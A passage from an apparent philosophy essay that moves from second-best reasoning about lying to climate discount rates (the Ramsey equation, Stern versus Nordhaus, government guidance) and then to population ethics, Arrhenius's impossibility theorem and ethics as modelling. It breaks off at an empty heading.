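The ideal is for both countries to disarm. If the rival is certain to keep its weapons, a country that disarms gets 0 instead of 4, and the two countries' total falls from 8 to 4, even though that country has done its part and the world contains fewer weapons. If the chance that the rival will disarm is *p*, disarming is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better than staying armed only when *p* is above 40%.

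A country that trusts its rival less than this might keep its weapons while proposing a treaty and inspections. In the ideal world no country would have weapons or inspectors, but this policy may be the best way to reach that world. So a good practical rule doesn't have to resemble the ideal, even when everyone who follows the rule shares that ideal.

This is a problem for one part of Korsgaard's theory. She says that we can use an ideal to identify the least bad of several imperfect options, because it is the one closest to ideal conduct. Augustine recommended a reply that stays close to perfect honesty. If the pursuers ask whether the man is in a particular place, the householder should say that he knows where the man is but will never reveal it. The pursuers then know whom to torture. A plain lie is further from the ideal of honesty but much more likely to save both men.

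The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out a limit to this kind of argument. If we describe outcomes only by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, the best outcome we can reach is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. Disarming alone is closer to the ideal than mutual armament if we count weapons, but mutual armament is closer if we count what each country gets, because 4 is nearer to 10 than 0 is.

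Whether an option is close to the ideal therefore depends on what is valuable in itself, and the dispute about lying is over whether truthfulness is. A utilitarian will say that truthfulness, like the number of weapons, matters only for its effects, while Korsgaard will say that it is part of what makes the ideal worth wanting, so even a justified lie involves a loss. We can't use the second-best argument to decide which of them is right.

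The theory of second best may affect the choice of moral principles as well as policies. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem to the question of which principles people should aim to put into practice. If some people will never follow one principle in an ideal set, everyone else may do better with a different set than with the remaining principles.

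### Who still disagrees about the lie

Suppose the lie saves the friend, and nobody trusts anyone less because of it. Constant says the householder has broken no duty, since the murderer had no right to the truth. An act consequentialist agrees that the lie was right, because it saved a life. Korsgaard would also tell the householder to lie, though she thinks it appropriate to regret having to. All three would give the householder the same advice, but they still disagree about why the lie was justified and whether it was a loss in itself.

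They have more to disagree about in the soloist's case. She is not using her friend's honesty for any evil purpose, so Korsgaard's reason for departing from the ideal does not apply to the compliment. Korsgaard could side with Ruth against Owen even if the soloist never learned the truth and was happier for the lie. Constant would have to decide whether the soloist has a right to a truth that would hurt nobody but her.

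Kant rejects the advice to lie to the murderer. He considered this case and concluded that his rule against lying still held, so it would be no use telling him that the rule suits only an ideal world. Many people who say "never lie" would make an exception once they heard the example, so they were probably describing how honest people should treat one another. Anyone who hears the example and still says "never" disagrees with Constant, Korsgaard and the consequentialist about what a person may do to save a friend's life.

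## Climate policy and the weight given to future people

Cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefits go to people not yet born, so governments have to decide how heavily to weigh distant losses against present costs. Some economists derive the answer from ethical principles and call their approach prescriptive. Others take it from interest rates and other market returns, and call their approach descriptive. Unlike Kant and Constant, who openly argued about what a householder ought to do, this second group often presents its answer as a report of how people already behave.

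Psychologists use "prescriptive" and "descriptive" differently from these economists. The economists' prescriptive approach is closer to what Jonathan Baron calls normative, because it concerns how people ideally should weigh the future. Their descriptive approach ends in a recommendation to governments, which facts about markets can't support without a moral premise. Economists who leave that premise unstated make the dispute look more factual than it is.

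### The Ramsey equation

The social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a government marks down future costs and benefits. To find what a loss in a hundred years is worth today at a rate *r*, analysts divide it by (1 + *r*) a hundred times. Many governments set the rate with the help of an equation named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who worked on the problem in 1928:

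*r* = δ + η*g*

Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the annual rate at which welfare itself counts for less because it comes later. If δ is 1.5%, pain suffered a hundred years from now counts for about 23% as much as the same pain today. If δ is 0.1%, it counts for about 90% as much.

The rest of the equation is about wealth. In it, *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, after inflation, and η (eta) measures how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and when η is 2, it does a quarter as much. Economists often treat η as a measure of aversion to inequality. If growth continues, people alive today are poorer than future people, so a strong aversion to inequality is a reason to spend less on the future. The equation deals only with consumption per person. Whether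 climate policy should also depend on how many people will exist is a question for population ethics.

Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government, and the Yale economist William Nordhaus chose very different values.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aversion to inequality, η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, *g* | 1.3% | 2% |
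| Discount rate, *r* | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | $249 | $4.73 |

Stern's values imply that a government should spend up to $249 now to prevent $1,000 of damage in a century, while Nordhaus's imply that it should spend less than $5.

Pure time preference accounts for only part of this gap. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's δ and kept his own η and *g*, his rate would fall to 4.1%, and the damage would be worth about $18. Different growth forecasts also account for some of the gap. If Stern used Nordhaus's growth rate and changed nothing else, his $249 would fall to about $125. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which is what his δ and η yield when growth is 1.5%. At that rate, the damage is worth about $12, still only a twentieth of Stern's figure.

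### Taking the rate from markets

Money a government spends on cutting emissions could earn a return elsewhere, and economists call this forgone return an opportunity cost. If other investments return 5.5% a year, $4.73 grows to $1,000 in a century. A government that spends $100 to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now could therefore do far more for future people by investing the $100 for them.

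Defenders of market rates also argue that people's saving and borrowing show how much they would give up now to have more later, and that economists have no special authority to overrule these preferences. Drupp and colleagues quote Nordhaus's jibe that economists who claim to know the right rate are "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

But there are many market rates. Drupp and colleagues report that between 1900 and 2016, short-term government bills returned an average of about 0.8% a year worldwide after inflation, and government bonds 1.8%. Private capital usually returns more, partly because investors want compensation for risk. One economist in their survey remarked that no interest rate exists for a hundred-year horizon. We could not work out δ from even a reliable market rate alone. With growth at 2%, a return of 5.5% fits a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 and equally fits a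 δ of zero and an η of 2.75.

Appealing to people's preferences also leaves out the people with the most at stake, since nobody born in 2100 can save or borrow today. A woman who saves for retirement shows how she values her own later years, but her saving is poor evidence of what she thinks she owes strangers and even poorer evidence of what she actually owes them.

### Deriving the rate from ethics

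Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod believed that the well-being of every generation should count equally. Stern took much the same view, but set δ slightly above zero to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to suffer the damage.

If all generations count equally, the gain to future people could outweigh almost any sacrifice by the living, because investments grow and there may be very many future people. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, surveyed philosophers who had written about discounting. One worried that a δ of zero would require people to save "damaging" amounts for distant descendants. This philosopher also thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer to us, which would justify a positive δ that falls to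 zero over a few generations.

Anyone who derives the discount rate from ethics also has to choose η, and that choice has consequences outside climate policy. When η is 2, a dollar for someone with a tenth of the average income counts a hundred times as much as a dollar for someone with the average income. If η measures aversion to inequality, an economist who uses this value to discount harm to richer descendants should also use it to weigh gains and losses to poor people alive now. The same value should apply to people who are still poor in a century, so harm to them should be discounted much less than average growth suggests.

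Another philosopher in the survey proposed an η of 1.5 for most effects but zero for wrongful harms to future generations, such as climate change. With η at zero, damage counts the same however rich its victims are. Similarly, a driver who dents a rich man's car owes him the full cost of the repair. This philosopher uses the discount rate to distinguish between harming people and failing to benefit them, which an ordinary utilitarian calculation does not do.

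### Three claims with one symbol

Chalmers's advice to give each meaning its own word is useful because people use "the discount rate" to make at least three claims. They may be forecasting what investments will return, saying that a public project uses up money that would otherwise earn that return, or judging how much a dollar should count when it goes to someone who lives later.

The Ramsey equation makes these claims easy to confuse because it describes an economy that saves as much as it should. There, the return on capital equals δ + η*g*, so the market rate and the ethical rate are the same. Real economies have taxes, pollution and savers who ignore later generations, so the two rates can differ. As Drupp and colleagues recall, William Baumol wrote in 1968 that economists search for a discount rate in the "dark jungles of the second best". Lipsey and Lancaster's warning implies that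 a rate that would be right in an ideal economy may be wrong in a real one.

Suppose capital returns 5.5% a year, and a dollar of future consumption should lose only 1.4% of its weight each year. A government has $100 and three ways to use it.

| Use of $100 | What people get in 100 years | Worth today at 1.4% | Worth today at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it on people alive now | Nothing | $100 | $100 |
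| Prevent climate damage | $1,000 | $249 | $4.73 |
| Invest it for them at 5.5% | About $21,100 | About $5,270 | $100 |

Even at Stern's rate, investing the money is better than preventing the damage. So one economist can oppose the climate project because investment would do more for future people, and another can support it because it is better than spending the money now, without contradicting each other. They are comparing the project with different alternatives, and which alternative is realistic is a factual question. Governments rarely keep a fund intact for a century, and any later government could spend it. Money may also be a poor substitute for what climate change destroys. Twenty of the economists Drupp and colleagues surveyed mentioned that goods people don't buy and sell, such as a stable environment, change in relative value.

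Some arguments in this dispute are confused. People's wish to have good things sooner doesn't imply that the welfare of later people matters less. The fact that 1.4% would be a poor forecast of the return on capital is not an objection to Stern's view of what we owe later people.

A moral disagreement remains if the government must either spend the money on people alive now or prevent the damage. At a discount rate of 1.4% it should prevent the damage, and at 5.5% it should not. An economist who accepts every fact in the example and still prefers to spend the money on people alive now thinks they may keep $100 at a cost of $1,000 to their descendants. That may be defensible, since the descendants will probably be richer, but it needs a moral defence.

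### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists to see whether they split into two schools, one trusting markets and the other ethics. They wrote to 627 economists who had published relevant work in leading journals, and 197 responded, 185 of them with numbers. The recommended long-term discount rates, for risk-free benefits and after inflation, ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. Thirty percent recommended Stern's 1.4% or lower, and only 9% recommended Nordhaus's 4.5% or higher, but 77% said they would be comfortable with 2%.

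About 80% of the economists thought that both ethics and market returns should influence the rate. On average, they gave ethics 61.5% of the weight. The figures imply that an economist who relied entirely on ethics would recommend a rate about two percentage points lower than one who relied entirely on markets. The economists also disagreed about pure time preference. The most common value of δ was zero, but the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest answer was 8%.

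Most of them did not rely on the Ramsey equation alone either. Only 36 recommended the rate implied by their own values of δ, η and *g*, and the average recommendation was about 1.2 percentage points lower than the equation's result. Many wanted to allow for the risk that growth would be lower than expected, or for the growing scarcity of environmental goods.

Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. They identified 46 with relevant expertise. Of these, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers. Among the 11 who recommended a rate, the median was 2.4% and the mean was 2.27%, the same as the economists' mean. Ten of the 11 found 2% acceptable.

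The philosophers had different reasons. Their median δ was 0.075%, compared with the economists' 0.5%, and on average they gave ethics 78.5% of the weight. Their median η was also higher, at 1.25 compared with 1, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Nesje and colleagues entered each group's median δ and η into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. With either pair of values, the best policy limited warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century. The social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was $219 for 2020 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'.

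The Ramsey equation shows how this can happen. The philosophers' discount rate is 0.075% + 1.25*g* and the economists' is 0.5% + *g*, where *g* is annual growth. At 1.7% growth, the economists' average forecast, both rates are 2.2%. The philosophers discount later people less than the economists do for living later but more for being richer, and at that growth rate the two differences cancel. In DICE, growth varies over time, so they cancel only approximately.

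Eleven answers are too few to establish that two professions agree. None of the philosophers gave the median pair of values, and only six of the ten complete pairs kept warming below 2°C. Another 14 philosophers gave no numbers, so they can't be counted as agreeing with the average answer. Nesje and colleagues attribute this reluctance to discomfort with the utilitarian framework behind the equation. Several philosophers preferred to discuss rights, duties or limits on environmental damage.

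### The rates governments use

American officials have changed their guidance on discount rates twice in three years. In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies assess regulations, told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. According to the American Action Forum, 3% stands for society's rate of time preference and 7% for the average return on private capital before tax. In 2023, OMB replaced both with 2%, and the National Law Review reports that the rate would have fallen gradually to 1.1% for effects after 2163. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the research group EDGI, quotes President Trump's order to withdraw this guidance and restore the 2003 version. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, likewise restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes.

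OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms that agencies must again use discount rates of both 3% and 7% in cost-benefit analysis. At 3%, $1,000 of damage in a century is worth about $52 today, and at 7%, $1.15. The rates differ mostly because of the opportunity cost of capital. But Nesje and colleagues quote a passage from the 2003 guidance about the "special ethical considerations" that arise in comparing costs and benefits across generations.

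Ethics played a smaller part in the lower rate of 2023 than its supporters and critics might think. The American Action Forum describes the method behind OMB's draft figure of 1.7% as essentially an update of a decades-old calculation. Interest rates had fallen, so a market-based approach gave a lower figure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, opposed the draft in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*. It argued that society is not a person with preferences about time, and asked OMB to admit that choosing any social discount rate is a normative decision. Many defenders of low rates would agree that the choice is normative. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the nine reviewers OMB consulted, reports that most of them thought fundamental parts of the new approach to discounting were ill-advised.

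British guidance has started from social welfare since 2003, when HM Treasury abandoned the opportunity-cost approach and built its rate from the Ramsey equation. It set pure time preference at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, then added 1% for the risk of catastrophe, which gave 3.5%. The rate fell for effects more than 30 years away. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), written for the Treasury by two economists who had worked on both expert surveys, recommended 3%. The government has lowered the headline rate to that figure (University of York, 2026).

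Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and lowered growth to 1.5%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of an economic disaster is a reason to save more, which gave 1.875%. After comparing this with surveys, foreign guidance and the return on inflation-protected government bonds, which was slightly over 2%, they settled on 2% and added 1 percentage point for risk. They treat the equation as a heuristic, warn against taking it too literally and call its precise form a pragmatic simplification. The ideal standard behind it is social welfare, and they want analysts to assess welfare directly for effects more than about 125 years away, because small errors in the rate compound over time. They also recommend showing the undiscounted costs and benefits of projects that affect several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

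The reason for the extra 1% matters even when the figure stays the same. The Treasury had added it mainly to account for catastrophes that might wipe out a project's benefits. Freeman and Groom keep it because most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well, which makes those benefits less valuable. This leaves the rate for most projects unchanged, but a pandemic preparedness programme brings its benefits in bad times, so they would subtract 0.5% instead of adding 1%. The programme's rate would then be 1.5%, and a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would be worth about £640 today, compared with £412 at the standard rate.

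### When the answers come apart

Agreement on climate policy is useful because a government can tax carbon without first deciding why future people matter. But it is weak evidence that the dispute over principles was a confusion, because people with conflicting principles can support the same policy. To see whether economists and philosophers still disagree about principles, we need to ask what policies they would support if the facts that make their answers coincide were different.

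If consumption stopped growing, greater future wealth would no longer be a reason to discount, and only δ would remain. Damage of $1,000 a century from now would then be worth about $928 today on the philosophers' median value of δ and about $607 on the economists'. A $700 policy to prevent that damage would be worthwhile on the philosophers' value but not on the economists', even if everyone agreed about growth, the damage and what else the money could do.

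Or suppose growth continues at 2% and people in a century are seven times as rich. An economist with an η of 2 would give each dollar of damage to them about a fiftieth of the weight of a dollar of damage to people today, before applying any pure time preference. The philosopher who sets η at zero for wrongful harm would not reduce the weight because of their wealth, since on this view being rich does not weaken a victim's claim against the people who caused the damage.

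Stern and Nordhaus could settle some of their differences by agreeing on a growth forecast and on how money not spent on the climate would be used. They could also agree that 5.5% is a fair estimate of the return on capital. Someone who still defended a δ of 1.5% would be claiming that it is permissible to give less weight to people's welfare because they will live later, and we can't use interest rates to determine whether that is true.

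## Population ethics, where the principles contradict one another

Population ethics studies how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field argue about imaginary populations, stipulate every relevant fact, and often give proofs, so their rankings of these populations are not rules of thumb. They still disagree a great deal, though we should expect very little disagreement here if ethical disagreement were mostly a confusion between rules of thumb and ideal standards. They have also proved that several principles most people find obvious contradict one another.

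A population axiology is a ranking of populations from better to worse. Act consequentialists, and anyone else who gives consequences some weight, need such a ranking to say which act has the best consequences, though it isn't itself a criterion of rightness.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, give a short argument against what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Suppose we can add either a group of people whose lives are barely worth living or an equally large group whose lives are excellent. If both additions leave the world as good as it was, they are equally good, but it is surely better to add the people with excellent lives.

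### The repugnant conclusion

Total utilitarians rank populations by adding up everyone's welfare. Suppose a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it scores zero, an excellent life scores 100, and a life barely worth living, which Derek Parfit pictured as one of potatoes and Muzak, scores 1.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
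| Z | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion | 1 |

On the total view, Z is better than A. However large or happy A is, a big enough Z has more total well-being. This implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

Average utilitarians prefer A, but they face a different problem. Suppose A exists and we must add either 10 million people in torment, at -100 each, or a billion people with modestly good lives, at 10 each. Adding the people in torment reduces the average to 99.8, while adding the others reduces it to 91.8, so the average view favours adding the people in torment. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

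Critical-level views run into similar trouble. They subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If the amount is 5, each person in Z counts as -4, so Z is very bad. But adding 10 million people at welfare 1 then lowers the total by 40 million, while adding a million people at -10 lowers it by only 15 million, so it is again better to add the people who suffer.

The average view doesn't even avoid the repugnant conclusion in every form. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers cases where many other people exist whatever we do. Suppose there are a quadrillion of them, with an average welfare of zero. Adding the people of A raises the average to about 0.001, and adding the people of Z raises it to about 0.002, so on the average view Z is the better addition.

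Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears have proved that the most commonly discussed axiologies all imply something like this, and they conclude that nobody can reasonably demand a theory that avoids it. Arrhenius thinks similar results show only that this broader requirement is too strong to be a fair test of a theory.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Accepting the repugnant conclusion is one way to escape the contradiction, so Arrhenius looked for a contradiction that would remain even for people who accept it. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces the demand to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker condition that is harder to reject, and proves that no axiology can satisfy all five of the theorem's conditions.

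1. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better. It is hard to see what could count against it.
2. **Non-elitism.** A slight loss to one of the best-off people is worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. To reject this is to hold that a tiny benefit to someone at the top can matter more than large benefits to any number of people at the bottom.
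3. **Non-extreme priority.** A slight loss to one person is worth accepting if enough other people go from lives barely worth living to excellent lives.
4. **Weak non-sadism.** There is some amount of misery, perhaps a million lives of torture, that it is never better to add to the world than any number of lives worth living.
5. **Weak quality addition.** There is some number of awful lives such that adding them, together with any number of lives barely worth living, is no better than adding enough excellent lives.

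Each condition requires only that some large enough number exist, so it allows very demanding views about how many people must benefit. The contradiction appears when we apply the conditions in turn to five populations. The numbers below are invented and kept small to make them easy to read.

| Population | Excellent lives | Lives barely worth living | Lives of torment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 million | 0 | 1 |
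| Q | 10 million | 9.99 billion | 0 |
| R | 0 | 10 billion | 0 |
| S | 0 | 10 billion, each slightly better than in R | 0 |
| T | 1 million | 9,998,999,998 | 2 |

- Q is at least as good as P, by weak non-sadism. Both contain the same excellent lives, and Q adds lives worth living where P adds a life of torment.
- R is at least as good as Q, by non-elitism. We take a little from one well-off person, bring some of the worst-off up to just below where that person was, and repeat this until everyone is at the same low level. The people who started at the bottom end up slightly better off.
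- S is better than R, by egalitarian dominance.
- T is at least as good as S, by non-extreme priority. Two people sink by small steps from lives barely worth living into torment, while a million others rise to excellent lives.
- P is at least as good as T, by weak quality addition. Both contain a million excellent lives and one life of torment. T adds another life of torment and almost 10 billion lives barely worth living, and P adds 9 million excellent lives.

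So P is at least as good as T, T is at least as good as S, S is better than R, R is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as P. Then P is better than itself, which is impossible. Anyone who accepts all five conditions contradicts themselves, unless they deny, as Larry Temkin and a few others do, that "at least as good as" is transitive.

Total utilitarians reject weak quality addition, because almost 10 billion slightly positive lives contain more total welfare than 9 million excellent ones. Average utilitarians reject weak non-sadism, because average welfare is far lower in Q than in P.

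Not quite everyone accepts conditions of this kind, although *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* describes them as ones that everyone seems to agree a reasonable moral theory must fulfil. The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that population ethics lacks a satisfactory theory, because he does not accept that one person's happiness can counterbalance another person's suffering. Someone who shares his view will refuse to go from S to T, since the happiness of the million people who flourish cannot counterbalance the suffering of the two in torment. Knutsson thinks people disagree about which theories are satisfactory mainly because their intuitions and background ideas differ.

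### Haydn, the oyster and very small risks

Two of the steps depend on slight losses adding up to a large one. Thomas (2018) objects that theorems like this one take the structure of welfare for granted. An example by the philosopher Roger Crisp shows how the assumption might fail. A soul in heaven can choose either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster's life of mild pleasure, which can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

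We can represent this by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods such as simple pleasure. We compare the lower goods only when the higher goods are tied. Haydn might score (10, 0) and the oyster (0, 1,000,000), so Haydn's life is better. On this lexical view, a person can't go from an excellent life to one barely worth living through slight losses alone, because losing the last of the higher goods is never slight. The chain of populations therefore can't be completed, and the view satisfies all five conditions. Thomas concludes that the theorems show how difficult it is to find a satisfactory axiology, but perhaps not that it is impossible.

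In 2021 the philosopher Elliott Thornley repaired the proof by replacing slight losses with slight risks. Our choices never guarantee a particular population, so a useful axiology has to rank options that might each lead to several different populations. Suppose that raising one person's risk of losing the higher goods by one in a thousand is acceptable if 500 other people each gain enough. If we make that trade a thousand times, the person is certain to lose the higher goods and 500,000 people have gained. The lexical view was designed to rule out that kind of trade, so the contradiction returns.

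Thornley's conditions require only that some increase in risk be small enough, and it could be as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰. If someone had tossed a coin with that chance of landing heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head by now would be below one in 10⁷³.

A defender of the lexical view can still refuse the trade, but must then say that no amount of ordinary pleasure, for any number of people, would justify exposing one person to such a risk of losing the higher goods. Few people live as if they believed this. Anyone who drives to the seaside for an afternoon in the sun accepts a far greater risk of losing everything that matters to them.

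### Which intuition is the faulty heuristic?

Perhaps the contradiction arises because human intuitions are heuristics that work for families and villages but fail for populations of trillions. Hare, who said much the same about intuitions in rare cases, accepted the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius and colleagues list him with Michael Huemer, Torbjörn Tännsjö and others who argue that its repugnance is an illusion or rests on a misunderstanding.

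The diagnosis is somewhat plausible. In ordinary life, it is good advice not to let a population grow until everyone is barely getting by, since crowded, poor societies tend to be fragile. Nobody can picture two trillion people, so someone who tries to imagine Z may see a large, miserable crowd and forget that everyone in it has a life worth living. These errors would make Z seem worse than it is, much as Sunstein thought moral heuristics mislead people about airbags.

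But Arrhenius and colleagues point out that the total view has an implication that is harder to explain away. On the total view, A, with its 10 billion excellent lives, is worse than a population with a billion people in torment, at -100 each, and 2 trillion people at 1 each, because the second population's total is 1.9 trillion. This is the very repugnant conclusion, and a person who recoils from it need not be mistaking lives worth living for lives of misery, because a billion of these people really are in misery.

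The charge of faulty intuition also applies to the principles on the other side. Non-elitism is most convincing when we imagine a single step, in which someone comfortable loses a little and some poor people gain a lot, but the proof applies it repeatedly. Suppose there are 50 steps between an excellent life and one barely worth living, and that raising up one poor person is enough to justify each step. The first step turns one excellent life and one poor one into two lives slightly below excellent. Each of those two is then paired with another poor life for the next step. After 50 steps, a single excellent life has become 2⁵⁰ lives, or about 1.1 quadrillion, all barely worth living. If our intuitions about trillions of lives are unreliable, so is the intuition that this whole series makes things no worse.

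Egalitarian dominance is much safer, because it is just as compelling for two people as for two trillion. So the diagnosis may help people decide which of the five conditions to give up, but it leaves several candidates and does not make the five consistent. Total utilitarians will say the faulty heuristic is our dislike of Z, and lexical theorists will say it is our confidence that small losses can always be compensated.

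Some philosophers fear that if principles this compelling can't all be true, we shouldn't trust any moral intuition. Moberger (2024) rejects this worry in *Impossible Ethics*. He grants that if someone proved "1 + 1 = 2" inconsistent with "2 + 2 = 4", we should doubt our grasp of arithmetic in general. But he contrasts this with a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose is extremely plausible. These claims can't all be true, but all but one are. Arrhenius's theorem has five conditions rather than a trillion, but four of them could still be true. Moberger adds that people can sometimes reject one principle without casting doubt on the others, especially if it is less compelling and rests on different considerations.

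Shelly Kagan suggested to Temkin that the inconsistency would be easier to accept if morality were only a tool for various purposes, because the best tool might be inconsistent. Neither gives up the idea of moral truth for this reason. The suggestion fits the view that moral rules summarise our own attitudes, which may well conflict. But someone who holds that view can't also say that an intuition about Z is mistaken because it fails to match the moral truth.

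### Ethical theories as models

Kulveit treated deontology and virtue ethics as approximations to consequentialism. Joe Roussos, a colleague of Arrhenius's in Stockholm, has a more general idea that does not assume any familiar theory is the exact one. In *Modelling in Normative Ethics* (2022), he argues that we can interpret much work in ethics as modelling, which means studying a simplified stand-in for something that is hard to study directly.

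Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, explains the method with a fish pond. Fish breed, but crowding slows them down, so he represents the population with an equation:

*N*ₜ₊₁ = 4*N*ₜ(1 - *N*ₜ)

Here *N* is the number of fish as a share of what the pond can hold, and *t* counts weeks. If the pond is 10% full, the equation gives 36% the next week, then 92%, then 29%. Roussos ignores differences between fish, leaves out fishing, and then studies the equation instead of the pond. He doesn't claim that the equation is true of other ponds.

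A modeller also has to know which results to disregard. If the pond is exactly half full, the equation gives a full pond the next week and an empty one the week after. A sensible ecologist wouldn't take this to mean that the fish were about to vanish. Roussos calls such unintended by-products artefacts, and he thinks that every model needs a "key", like the key to a map, for relating its results to the world.

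Modellers use two kinds of idealisation. Galilean idealisations distort something, as when physicists treat a surface as frictionless. Aristotelian idealisations leave things out so that researchers can study a few features in isolation. Population axiologies contain both. Philosophers give each person's welfare an exact number, although real welfare is probably vaguer, and they leave out how people came to exist and whether anyone wronged them.

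Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are really idealisations that make a theory easier to work with. Decision theorists, for example, often assume that a person has an exact credence in every proposition, though almost nobody does and it isn't obvious that anyone should. Roussos thinks that other assumptions belong in a model because they are norms. One is that a person who is more confident of rain than of snow, and of snow than of hail, should be more confident of rain than of hail. Users of a model therefore need to know whether an assumption is a norm or an idealisation. In ethics and decision theory it is easy to confuse the two, and the mistake is similar to confusing a rule of thumb with an ideal standard.

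Several models of one thing can be useful at once. Roussos borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Teller, in which scientists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study waves and as a collection of moving particles when they study how ink spreads. Each model is adequate for its purpose, and neither is the final description of water. *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics* takes a similar position, that theories such as consequentialism are ways of thinking through hard problems. On this view, they can't be true or false, and different problems may call for different theories.

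The comparison with water helps less when we use two models to answer the same question. Someone could use average welfare to compare living standards in two countries and total welfare to judge the loss if humanity died out. But the total view implies that Z is better than A, and the average view implies that it is worse, so we can't accept both.

### What a theorem about models proves

Roussos thinks modelling offers a new way to understand impossibility theorems in population ethics. If axiologies are models, Arrhenius has proved that no single model of this kind can meet all five conditions in every comparison. This would be no more alarming than learning that no single model of water is best for studying both waves and the spread of ink. The contradiction might also be an artefact of the model, as the empty pond is, produced by how philosophers represent welfare.

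Scientists can test whether a result is an artefact of an idealisation by changing the idealisation and seeing whether the result survives. We can treat the dispute over Haydn and the oyster as a test of this sort. Lexical theorists replaced the single scale of welfare with two scores, and the contradiction disappeared. Thornley then used small risks to reproduce the contradiction without the single scale. So the contradiction is probably not just a product of measuring every life on one scale. It could still depend on another idealisation, such as the assumption that populations can be as large as we like.

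Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, recommend models partly because models are more local and less ambitious than theories. People who disagree can use the same model to make their principles precise and find where they disagree. The five populations above can be used this way. A total utilitarian and a follower of Knutsson may both say they reject the argument, but the first objects to ranking P at least as high as T, and the second to ranking T at least as high as S.

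This clarifies the disagreement without removing it. Roussos admits that people may want universal truths and that models provide something much more limited. A total utilitarian who offers the total view only as a model for populations of ordinary size doesn't need to defend the repugnant conclusion, because Z lies outside the model's intended range. But that person is no longer offering a criterion of rightness for every case, and hasn't said whether Z would be better than A.

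### Who decides what a model leaves out?

The sharpest criticism of ethics as modelling comes from a dispute about medicine. Wagner, drawing on Roussos, proposed that clinicians treat ethical theories as models that each bring out a different aspect of a difficult case. In *Whose models?*, Hardman and Hutchinson (2023) reply with two objections.

One is that clinicians don't need a simplified stand-in for real situations. Hardman and Hutchinson repeat an old joke that sociologists who prefer abstract theory to watching people are like an archaeologist who refuses a trip in a time machine to the civilisation he studies. A surgeon considering whether to remove a patient's prostate can talk to the patient, and Hardman and Hutchinson think the details of such situations teach more than any simplified picture of them.

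This objection has some force in a hospital but very little in population ethics. Nobody can visit Z or talk to the people who would live in 2300 under a policy that no government has adopted yet. Like real archaeologists, who have no time machine, population ethicists have to use indirect methods.

The other objection is that modellers beg the question. Ecologists who study a pond already agree about what they can ignore, but in ethics people often disagree about what matters, so anyone who leaves a feature out of a model has already taken a side. In population ethics, for example, Knutsson's considerations against creating new beings include the harm they may do to others, the risks they will face, and the fact that they can't consent. None of these appears in a table of population sizes and welfare levels. Readers who compare many such tables may come away thinking that only population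 size and welfare matter, although nobody has argued for that.

The best reply begins with Elgin's (2022) argument, in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, that modellers often ought to ignore features of the world, because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for. The conflict between the five conditions is such a pattern, and no one would have found it by considering every detail of real families and governments.

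A modeller can also leave something out without claiming that it doesn't matter. Arrhenius's conditions include the clause "other things being equal", so they apply only when consent, risk and blame are the same on both sides. A critic can then build a second model in which these differ and see which verdicts change. Used this way, a model supports the conditional conclusion that these principles conflict if only welfare differs. Hardman and Hutchinson are still right that no model can establish that only welfare matters. If every modeller in a field omits the same thing, comparing their models won't reveal it, and someone has to notice it by looking at actual cases.

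### Whether policy can wait

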